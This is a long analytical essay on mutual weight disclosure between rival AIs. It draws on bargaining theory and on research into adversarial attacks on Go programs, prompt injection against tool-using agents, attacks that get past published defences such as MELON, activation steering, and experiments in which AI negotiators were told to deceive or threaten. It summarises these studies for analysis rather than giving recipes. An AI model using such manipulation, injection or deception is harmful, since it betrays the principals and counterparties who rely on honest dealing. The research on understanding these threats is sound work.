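# What an AI Risks by Showing Its Weights to a Rival

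## Why would an AI show its weights to a rival, and what would it hand over?

In mutual disclosure, two AI systems with different goals let each other examine their weights, the learned numbers that, together with the network's design, determine how an AI turns inputs into outputs. The systems might act for competing firms or hostile states, or pursue goals of their own. Each shows its weights so that the other can check what goals it has and whether it will keep an agreement. Human negotiators rely on reputation, contracts and courts because they cannot inspect each other's minds.

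The idea comes from a branch of game theory about players who can read each other's decision procedures. AI safety researchers took it up because it bears on whether advanced AIs could make deals that people could not. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a much-discussed forum post, starts from the expectation that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions (the scores each uses to rank outcomes) and acting as a single agent. Sceptics answer that a rival who has studied an AI's weights can use that knowledge against it. An AI's exposure cost is whatever it loses because a rival has had such access.

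### Why two AIs might fail to strike a deal

The usual account of why rational parties fail to agree comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides would do better to agree on the war's eventual outcome beforehand and save the expense. In his example, two players quarrel over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

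In the general version, the prize is worth 1, *p* is the chance that side A wins a war, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are what each side would lose by fighting. If both sides are indifferent to risk, A will accept no less than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will concede no more than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between these two reservation values, which are the worst terms each side would accept.

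So a deal should nearly always exist, and Fearon found two convincing reasons why the parties miss it. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve. If both players in the $100 quarrel feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could resolve this by sharing what they know, but neither has reason to believe the other. When an announcement requires no sacrifice, weak and strong parties will both make whichever one draws the smallest demand from the opponent, so the opponent learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had expected the Russians to bluster and took his warning for bluster. States can try to be more convincing by doing something expensive, such as mobilising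 troops, but this may bring on the war it was meant to prevent.

The other reason is the commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. A shift in power creates a similar problem. If A will be stronger next year, it will demand more then, whatever it promises now, so B may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

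In Fearon's commitment problems, the parties understand each other's motives perfectly yet still cannot trust the bargain. An AI that opens its weights can show its rival what its goals are, but two gunslingers who knew each other's goals in full would be no safer. The weights would also have to show that the AI has a settled disposition to keep the agreement, even when it would gain by breaking it.

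Both problems carry over to AIs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between humans and an AI with broadly human abilities. It finds both kinds of failure especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. One AI assessing another would face the same difficulties. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also cites a small piece of experimental evidence from Lewis and colleagues (2017), in which an agent that had learned to negotiate by trial and error, under incomplete information, failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated human negotiators did.

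DiGiovanni and Clifton, who wrote the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, also see a solution that states lack. Computer systems might become far better than people at showing how they work inside, and at committing to act a certain way if the other side does the same. They treat such transparency as an ideal case that sets an upper bound on how well self-interested agents could cooperate.

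### Programs that read each other

The simplest proof that reading can produce cooperation is in *Program Equilibrium*, by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004). It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers, who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other opens theirs. Let *a* be the payoff to each when both cooperate, *d* the payoff to each when both refuse, *c* the payoff for refusing while the other cooperates, and *b* the payoff for cooperating while the other refuses, with *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Refusing gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, because *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. Two rational players who meet once therefore get *d* each, although both would have received *a* by cooperating.

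Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that makes the choice and can read the other player's program. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. The texts match, so each player receives *a*. If one player submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the deviator gets *d* at best. Neither player gains by switching, and Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with that property a program equilibrium. He then extends the result from the prisoner's dilemma to other games, where players can reach any outcome the game allows, provided it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others were trying to minimize its payoff.

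The trick deals with the commitment problem. Between gunslingers, "I will cooperate if you will" is an empty promise because either may change his mind. If the promise is written as a program, the other side can read it in advance, and it will run exactly as written.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report an earlier verdict that the identity test is too fragile for practical use. One extra blank space would make two otherwise equal programs refuse to cooperate. Rival AIs would hardly ever pass the test, because networks that different owners trained on different data do not share their weights. Critch and colleagues study programs that look for reasons to cooperate rather than for identical code. One of them searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and refuses unless it finds one. As long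 as its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) has the programs simulate each other, which he argues takes less computation than proof.

These models all leave out what a player could lose by being read. A submitted program plays a single game, and its opponent can use the text only to choose a move in that game, so the text contains nothing worth stealing. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their paper, published nearly two decades after Tennenholtz's, as the first study of program equilibrium in which the players have private information. Unlike a submitted program, an AI that showed its weights would go on using them in all its other dealings, including later ones with the same rival.

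### What the weights contain

A neural network processes numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them through a fixed function to the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights or more. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the question.

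An inspector with black-box access to an AI can only ask it questions and read its answers. White-box access also includes the AI's weights and internal activity. The inspector can then calculate how a slight change in the input would alter the output, trace which internal activity accompanies a lie or a threat, and switch off parts of the network to see what they do.

Three degrees of access matter for a bargain between rivals:

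- With query access, the rival sends inputs and receives answers. The AI or its operator can cap the number of questions, keep a record of them and refuse some. The rival never sees the weights.
- In a sealed inspection, the rival's inspector works inside a closed facility. It can read the weights, run tests and watch the activations, but it leaves with an agreed report and nothing else. How much the rival gains depends on what that report may contain and on how tight the seal is.
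- A full copy is a file that the rival takes home. It can run the file as often as its hardware permits, retrain it, and experiment on it for years with nobody watching. The AI that handed it over has no means of getting it back, or of knowing what the rival does with it.

People who argue about "sharing source code" often do not specify whether they mean a sealed inspection or a copy. A sealed inspection would expose much less, and it could satisfy a rival that only wants to check for treachery.

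An AI's weights hold the skills it learned in training, such as writing software or spotting a weak argument. They also hold its dispositions, such as how readily it bluffs, how it weighs a sure gain against a gamble, and whether it keeps promises to parties that cannot punish it. Finally, they hold memorised facts, and sometimes whole passages of the training text. All of this is spread across the same billions of numbers, so it is difficult to show a rival one part and hide the rest.

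Much of what an AI negotiator would want to hide is stored outside its weights. Suppose an AI is negotiating a data centre lease for a company. Its weights hold its bargaining skill and whatever it learned in training about the market for data centres. The company's maximum rent is in the prompt, the text the AI receives at the start of the job, and the offers so far are in the running conversation. The AI's notes on the other side are in a file, its record of earlier negotiations is in a database, and the passwords and cryptographic keys that let it sign contracts or move money are in separate storage. A rival that obtained only the weights would have none of these. The exception is material the owner used for further training, which may leave traces in the weights. The rival could also learn some things indirectly by putting a copy of the AI in the same situation and watching what it decides.

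This division limits both what an AI can achieve by disclosing its weights and what it risks. In Fearon's terms, the weights are evidence of an AI's strength, but that strength also depends on its money, chips, allies and number of running copies, which the weights don't show. The weights are also evidence of its goals, but an AI with mild dispositions may be working under a ruthless instruction, which an inspector who never saw the prompt would miss. A rival that wanted real assurance would probably ask for the prompt and stored memory as well, and the AI would then reveal its current secrets along with its lasting traits.

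### The objection from security

In August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a hacker, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would endanger humanity. Among other things, they disagreed about whether two superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky thought they could. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (2023) wrote that he was 99 percent sure such cooperation is impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

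Hotz gave two main reasons. The first is that he expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", about which no other AI could prove anything useful. He acknowledged that researchers had shown that "modal agents", which reason about each other by formal logic, can cooperate. But Critch and colleagues note that those agents have unlimited time and memory and could not physically exist. Hotz's second reason is that the result assumes agents can read each other's source code, and he wrote that giving the other side that access in a negotiation is "the last thing I want to do".

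If AIs learn to read each other's weights, the complaint about inscrutable matrices disappears, but the complaint about access gets stronger because a better inspector learns more that it can use. This matters beyond the AIs' own profits. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a forum discussion of the debate, records Hotz's claim that humans might play several hostile AIs off against one another if those AIs could not coordinate.

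Hotz did not say in his post what the other side would do with the code, but he seems to have had in mind something like the mechanism in Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and his estimate was better informed because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim of strength, and to back it up Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely.

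An AI that shows its weights to a rival could end up in Japan's position in four ways. The rival may find situations in which the AI plays badly, which would make the AI easier to defeat. It may learn which words or circumstances sway the AI's decisions and use them to its advantage. It may work out the least the AI would accept and offer only that. If it keeps a full copy, it also gains a capable worker that it did not have to train, and it can use the copy to rehearse its dealings with the AI. Some of these losses depend on how the exchange takes place. One reply to Hotz is that the two sides could send specially built negotiating programs into a closed environment that releases only the verdict.

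Two technical problems tend to take over the discussion before it reaches this argument. The first is whether anyone can understand a large network well enough to identify its goals. The second is whether the weights on display are the ones in use, since an AI might present a harmless copy of itself and keep the real one running elsewhere. Either problem could be enough to stop an exchange. But even if both were solved, the security objection would remain, and the question would be the purely strategic one of whether the deal is worth what the rival will learn.

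No AI is known to have opened its weights to a rival, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that AI systems of the time could not be made this transparent. The evidence therefore has to come from related fields. Computer scientists have attacked models whose weights they held and measured how much the weights helped. Economists have worked out what bargainers gain and lose by revealing what they know, and arms-control inspectors have entered the military sites of hostile states under rules about what they may see. The attacks are the most direct evidence of how weights can be used against an AI, although the model under attack is usually fixed and cannot bargain or retaliate. Arms control is the closest match for the politics of inspection, but it offers little evidence about copying, because an inspector cannot copy a state the way a rival with the weights could copy an AI.

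## How much easier does the AI become to defeat?

A rival that knows where an AI plays badly can steer the contest into those situations. Game theorists measure the possible damage by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can win by playing the best reply to that known, fixed strategy than it could expect if both sides played perfectly. The measure fits zero-sum games best, because whatever one side wins, the other loses.

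Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. The loser of each round pays the winner 1, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this should always play paper, which beats rock in half the rounds, loses to scissors in a quarter and ties in the rest. The opponent then wins 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. Always playing rock would win nothing and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who knew nothing and picked moves at random would only break even. A patient opponent would notice after enough rounds that the agent favors rock, so disclosure here lets a rival exploit the agent sooner.

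In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. It can publish its strategy without losing anything, since every reply breaks even on average. But it must keep its random draws secret, because an opponent who knew them in advance would win every round. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) models this situation, in which a player can simulate its opponent but cannot predict the opponent's random choices. An AI can often randomise in the same way. A language model's weights produce a probability for each possible next word, and a random number generator outside the weights then picks one. A rival with the weights can compute the probabilities but cannot predict which word will be picked. If the operator sets the AI to always take the most probable word, though, the rival can predict its move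 by giving a copy the same input.

Perfect play is out of reach in most contests, and a good record against ordinary opponents does not show how close an AI has come to it. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program that aims for low exploitability, gives an example of programs that tie head to head but differ vastly in how much a worst-case opponent could win from them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) measured this worst-case loss for leading programs in two-player Texas hold'em, including the second and third best in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. A player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets, which alternate between one big blind (the larger forced bet) and half of one, for an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand (a benchmark also used in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). All the programs lost substantially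 more than that to a worst-case opponent, and those that simplified the game by grouping similar cards together lost more than 3 big blinds a hand, over four times as much as by folding. The test used each program's strategy for every hand it might hold, which an opponent at the table never sees.

So exposure hurts an AI most where its play is furthest from optimal. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating this distance exactly requires going through the entire tree of possible play, which is infeasible in large games. They instead train an opponent to exploit the strategy and measure how much it wins. An opponent trained this way learned to beat a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system. The result is only a lower bound, since a better-trained opponent might win more. An AI can therefore use this test to discover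 that it is unsafe to disclose, but it may still be unsafe if the test finds no weakness.

### How weights speed up the search for weaknesses

Anyone who can query an AI can look for its weaknesses by trial and error. An attacker with the weights can search more directly by calculating a gradient, which lists how strongly and in which direction a small change to each number in the input would move the output. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas an attacker with only query access has to nudge each number separately, which takes about 10,000 queries for an input of 10,000 numbers. Developers use much the same calculation to train networks, but they adjust the weights instead of the input. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call gradient attacks the greatest threat to neural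 networks when the attacker can see inside the model.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they suit inputs such as images, where a pixel can be slightly brighter. A word can only be swapped for another word, so a gradient is only a rough guide to what the swap would do. In a game or a negotiation, the effect of a move also depends on the rules and on what the other side does next, and an attacker usually cannot calculate a gradient through either.

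A rival that can follow the network's activations gets early warning of the AI's next move, because the network computes the move before making it. The rival may also learn how the AI rates its own position.

A full copy also lets the rival practise as often as it likes, with no operator to count its failures.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on the fragility of safety training in language models, also lists attacks that edit a model's weights or alter its activations while it runs. A rival can use these attacks on its own copy, but they don't affect the original, which runs on someone else's hardware. To defeat the original, the rival still needs a move or a message that reaches it as ordinary input.

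### An experiment with simulated football

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested how much it helps to see an opponent's activations in a computer football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, then froze them. They then trained four kinds of adversary against these targets, also for 50 million steps. The black-box adversary saw only the pitch. Another also saw the target's probabilities for its next action and its running estimate of how well it would do. A third saw the activations in the final layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of this.

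Every kind of adversary that could see inside the target did significantly better than the black-box one. The two that read the target's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

The same team found a smaller advantage with a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained adversaries to push the model towards toxic text by altering its activations. Adversaries that could also read the activations learned faster than those that couldn't, but after 150,000 steps both performed about equally well.

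The football adversaries saw the target's activations live at every step of the match, which a rival with the weights might not be able to do. The rival could instead run a copy alongside the real AI on the same input. That would work in football, where both sides see the same pitch. But a negotiating AI works from a prompt and notes that its rival does not have, so the copy's activations would only approximate the original's.

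Casper and colleagues did not expect their method to help malicious attackers much. They describe white-box attacks as a defender's advantage because developers normally have white-box access to their own systems and attackers do not. Mutual disclosure gives the rival the same access.

### What attackers did with a copy of a Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat a much stronger system without reading its weights. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They allowed themselves only gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any board position and see the output, but not look at the weights or calculate gradients. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary used that copy to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. Training the adversary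 took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

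As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited the flaws that a directed search against a copy found. Once the search had succeeded, attackers no longer needed the copy. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without help from a computer. A rival might likewise need only temporary access to the AI if it found a weakness simple enough to remember.

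Other Go programs shared KataGo's flaw. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. Human players have since used the ring strategy against several more. An AI that resembles an openly available one is therefore already partly exposed, so it loses less by showing its own weights. But showing them may also expose any allies and successors that resemble it.

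### White-box and black-box attacks on current models

Recent experiments suggest that gradients help an attacker less against language models than the football result implies. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested attacks on AI agents that use tools such as email and online banking. The attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read and succeeds if the agent obeys it, for instance by sending an email its user never asked for. This is a cruder aim than changing the AI's preferences or the concessions it will make.

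The white-box method used gradients to choose strings of characters. The black-box method had GPT-5 write messages and revise them based on the target's responses. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the white-box method succeeded in at most 24.1 percent of trials and the black-box method in 45.2 percent. The black-box method also took less time, about 0.6 hours per attack on a single task compared with 1.5. When the team replaced the gradient's guidance with random choices in two of the four task areas, the success rate rose from about 25 percent to about 33 percent.

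A rival with the weights can also run black-box attacks, and in private, so it is no worse off than a rival without them. Still, the gradients seem to have contributed little. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. In one of their tests, a gradient attack got past a defence 96 percent of the time, but an attack that learned by trial and error succeeded 98 percent of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who had only limited information about the target. On a selection of the tests, the participants collectively found a successful attack every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

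Access to the right model mattered more. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded in 22 to 36 percent of trials on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rival that has to practise on another developer's model therefore gains little. A copy of the real AI would solve that problem, but so would plentiful query access.

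A copy also lets the rival practice in secret. Against GPT-5, the black-box method succeeded in fewer than 5 percent of trials, but for 30 percent of the tasks it succeeded at least once in four independent attempts. Failed attempts on a live AI might give the rival away, so it can test messages on the copy first and bring only the successful one to the real encounter.

These results imply that disclosure adds less risk for an AI that its rival can already question freely, as it could a public product. They are much less reassuring for an AI that has only worked in private. They also probably understate what a capable inspector could do. Hofer and colleagues could run their gradient attack only on small open models, because the developers of the strongest models don't release the weights. And an inspector able to tell from the weights whether an AI will keep a promise could presumably also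 tell where its judgement fails, which is far more than a gradient reveals.

### Can the AI repair itself first?

An AI has its own weights long before a rival sees them, so it could search them for weaknesses and repair what it finds. There is good evidence that repairs stop the attacks they target. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate then fell almost to zero. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports another success in Gandalf, a puzzle in which attackers try to extract a password from a language model. Language models wrote new defences, which also had to let the system answer innocent questions. Within ten rounds, none of the attackers in the test could get the password.

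In that puzzle, however, the attackers had developed their methods before they faced the new defences. In the Go research, Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it recovered to a 47 percent win rate with a slightly different version of the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, again with gray-box access. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then included much more training on ring positions. This version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after the adversary was retrained, it won 92 percent of the time, and the retraining took only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary won 91 percent of its games by exploiting a new flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

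Next, the team had an attacker and a defender take turns improving for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender, beat the final defender 81 percent of the time. Finally, to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness, the team built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 percent of its games against a retrained attacker.

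The repairs did make attacks take more computing power. The fresh attacker's win rate dropped from 81 to 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions before each move. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to attack. If so, an AI with far more computing power than its rival might be able to show its weights safely. The training could require a lot of computing power, because in the nine-round contest finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender against them.

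Defences for language models have a worse record. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, and for most of these the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Three of the defences involved retraining the model on examples of attacks, a kind of repair an AI might make to its own weights. One of these, MetaSecAlign, failed 2 percent of the time against a standard set of attacks and 96 percent of the time against the adapted ones. Many other claims of success have not been tested this way. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14 of 37 papers used automated searches to build attacks, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on fixed templates.

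Some defences also depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. MELON, one of the 12, runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent attempts the same actions again, MELON flags them as the result of planted text. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of its design, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it. An AI could disclose its weights and keep a check like this secret, because the check sits outside them, but a rival that wanted to verify the whole system would ask to see the check too.

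An AI might do better if it trained from the start to be hard to exploit. Both Go teams point to methods that aim for equilibrium play, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. These methods have worked in poker and in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but those games have fixed rules and an agreed score, which most negotiations lack.

Disclosure also makes the AI harder to repair. If the AI changes its weights to close a gap that the rival has found, the rival no longer knows what it is dealing with and can reasonably demand another inspection. If the AI leaves them alone, it is playing a fixed strategy that the rival knows, and it stands to lose as much as its exploitability. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. Under a disclosure agreement, each update would probably require a new inspection,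 and the rival could then search the repaired weights for new gaps.

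## Can the rival learn how to influence its choices?

A rival can profit by influencing what an AI believes, prefers or concedes, even if the AI makes no mistakes. KataGo lost to its adversary because it misjudged the board, but an AI negotiating a data centre lease might read every offer correctly and still pay more than it had to, because the landlord knew that it tends to give way as a deadline approaches. Its owner would see an ordinary negotiation.

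Disclosure could help a rival learn how to influence the AI's choices. The rival could try arguments, offers and threats on a copy of the AI until one works. It could look for patterns in the activations that correspond to traits such as deference or fear of loss. Or it could discover a trigger or a loyalty that somebody trained into the AI.

A rival can influence an AI without seeing its weights, so only the extra influence that the weights provide counts as a harm of disclosing them. Most experiments on manipulation between AIs gave the manipulator only black-box access, so they measure how easily AIs can be manipulated but not how much easier access to the weights would make it.

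### Rehearsing on a copy

An AI's replies usually vary from run to run, so a message that works once may have worked by chance. A rival with a copy of the AI could write 200 versions of a message, try each one 50 times on the copy and keep the version that works most often. Doing this with the live AI would take 10,000 conversations, and its operator would probably notice.

Practising how to influence a model can also be cheap. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a black-box method that revises a product's description until a language model ranks the product higher. The method took three to five rounds of revision on average and cost about 1 to 6 cents per product. Descriptions tuned on GPT-4o also partly worked on Gemini-2.5, Claude-4 and Grok-3, so a rival without a copy of the AI's weights could get some of the benefit of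 having one by practising on a public model.

An agent's choice of tactic can greatly affect how often it gets the outcome it wants. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The influencing agent had only black-box access to the other agent, and the team told it to use persuasion, deception or threats. When it negotiated fairly, it got its preferred time in 3 percent of runs. With persuasion it did so in 36 percent, but another 35 percent ended without a meeting. With threats it got its preferred time in 54 percent of runs, and 45 percent ended without a meeting. Deception worked best, getting the preferred time in 70 percent of runs, with 13 percent ending without a meeting.

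Those breakdowns hurt both sides. Many happened because one of the target models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the influencer held out for more. By rehearsing on a copy, a rival could find out beforehand whether its target concedes or walks away.

The same team had agents try to steer another research agent into an unproductive line of work. Persuasion made the target change direction 21 percentage points more often on average, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to over 62 points, depending on which models the team paired.

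*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tested agents that asked other agents for concessions without threats or deception. Rephrasing a request gained the asker little, and the choice of receiving model mattered more. If that holds generally, a rival would waste much of the time it spent polishing messages. But fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) could make a receiving model less willing to refuse. A rival could discover such a change by practising on the actual weights, but not on the public version of the model.

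In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested cruder tactics in a simulated market. AI agents ordered food or hired contractors for customers, while other agents represented the businesses. Some businesses' descriptions included fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions aimed at the customers' agents. The manipulators had no access to those agents' weights and used the same fixed texts on every model.

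Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although in the restaurant market the strongest planted instructions won the manipulator an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often sent all of their payments to the manipulator. Planted instructions take control of the buyer, so they are closer to making an AI fail than to changing its preferences. The two small open models also paid more to businesses that used fake credentials or invented reviews, which is influence in the ordinary sense.

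All the models Bansal and colleagues tested for order effects accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. A seller could exploit this by answering quickly. It would learn to do so after a few days of trading, so disclosing the weights adds little when a weakness is this easy to see from outside.

### Finding traits in the activations

Some traits correspond to directions in a model's activations. To find one, researchers run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that does not, average the activations for each, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a steering vector, *v*. While the model runs, researchers can replace its activation *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away.

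Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) automated much of this for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can extract a trait's direction from only a plain-language description of the trait. Later researchers made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions, which include agreeableness, and combined them by simple arithmetic. A rival with white-box access could presumably start from a description such as "gives way under pressure".

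*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such directions can shift a model's preferences. The Anthropic team found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, without claiming that the model feels any of them. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85 percent of the time, so a shift of this size could reverse many choices. The team had full white-box access, and the experiment measured stated preferences, which may not carry over to bargaining.

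Fear of loss would be more useful to a rival. A loss-averse negotiator might turn down an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10, although the gamble is favorable on average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found little sign of ordinary loss aversion in Qwen3, an open model. When steered towards fear, the model accepted a risk of loss, however small, only if the gamble offered an extra gain. An AI in that state might accept a poor but certain offer when it could have held out for a better one.

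*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works on average but is more reliable for some behaviors than others. It works best when the examples used to find the steering direction all shift the activations the same way. Examples of deference to an expert and deference to a bully might shift them differently, so a rival that mixed the two could end up with a direction that works only some of the time.

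### Turning a direction into a message

Steering or otherwise tampering with a copy does not change the original. To influence the original, the rival has to find a message that, when the AI reads it, shifts its activations in the same way that steering shifted the copy's.

In principle, the rival should often be able to learn how to influence the AI's choices, because everything an AI reads changes its activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that prompting is a form of steering whose strength varies from word to word.

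In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested the conversion directly on small open models. Akar found a steering vector that made a model answer English questions in German, and recorded the activations it produced. Akar then used the model's gradients to search for a short string of text that would produce the same activations. With a separate string for each question, one model answered in German 87 percent of the time and another did so 97 percent of the time. In the first model, adding the steering vector itself at the same positions worked 90 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the text.

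A rival doesn't know exactly what will be in the real AI's context, so it needs a message that works in many contexts. Akar also searched for single strings that worked on 20 questions at once. On 30 new questions, these succeeded between 73 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the model. Strings often worked on related models, but one succeeded only 5 percent of the time on a larger model from the same family. When GPT-5.5 rewrote that string as readable text halfway through the search, the finished version worked every time on the larger model.

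This shows that conversion is possible, but answering in German is an easy test because a plain request might well have had the same effect. Asking a negotiator to be more afraid of losing a deal will not make it so. Akar also tried a second behavior, which converted less well, and did not test any bargaining traits.

Other researchers have searched for natural-sounding text that activates a chosen part of a model, building on a method from *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024). *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared white-box searches of this kind with GPT-4o, which worked from descriptions and examples. For 97 to 99 percent of the internal features compared, the white-box searches found text that activated the feature more strongly but read less naturally. But in a test of changing the next word of a story, GPT-4o did best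 once it was given the target word. Strongly activating a feature therefore may not change what the model does.

Text can also be an imprecise way to influence a model. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) made a model more cautious when it chose between a stock fund and US government bonds. Written instructions and direct changes to an internal feature both worked, but the direct changes gave smoother control, and instructions can activate unrelated concepts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, prompts shifted choices further than internal steering did, often to extremes. A rival that used text to seek a small extra concession might instead cause erratic behavior that alerts the AI's owner.

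In both of those experiments, the researchers controlled everything the model read. A rival in a negotiation writes only its own messages, and the AI has reason to distrust them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a user's message described a loss or a threat, the directions for sadness and fear became more active just before the model replied, even if the message named no emotion. But the shifts in preference came from steering, not from messages like these, so it is unclear how much a rival could influence the AI's choices through messages alone.

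### When the rival does not know the prompt

Sellers have a strong motive to influence AIs that recommend products, and researchers have tested ways of doing so with different degrees of access to the model. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), a seller with access to the weights used gradients to write a string of text for a coffee machine's product page. The string made the model much more likely to recommend that machine first.

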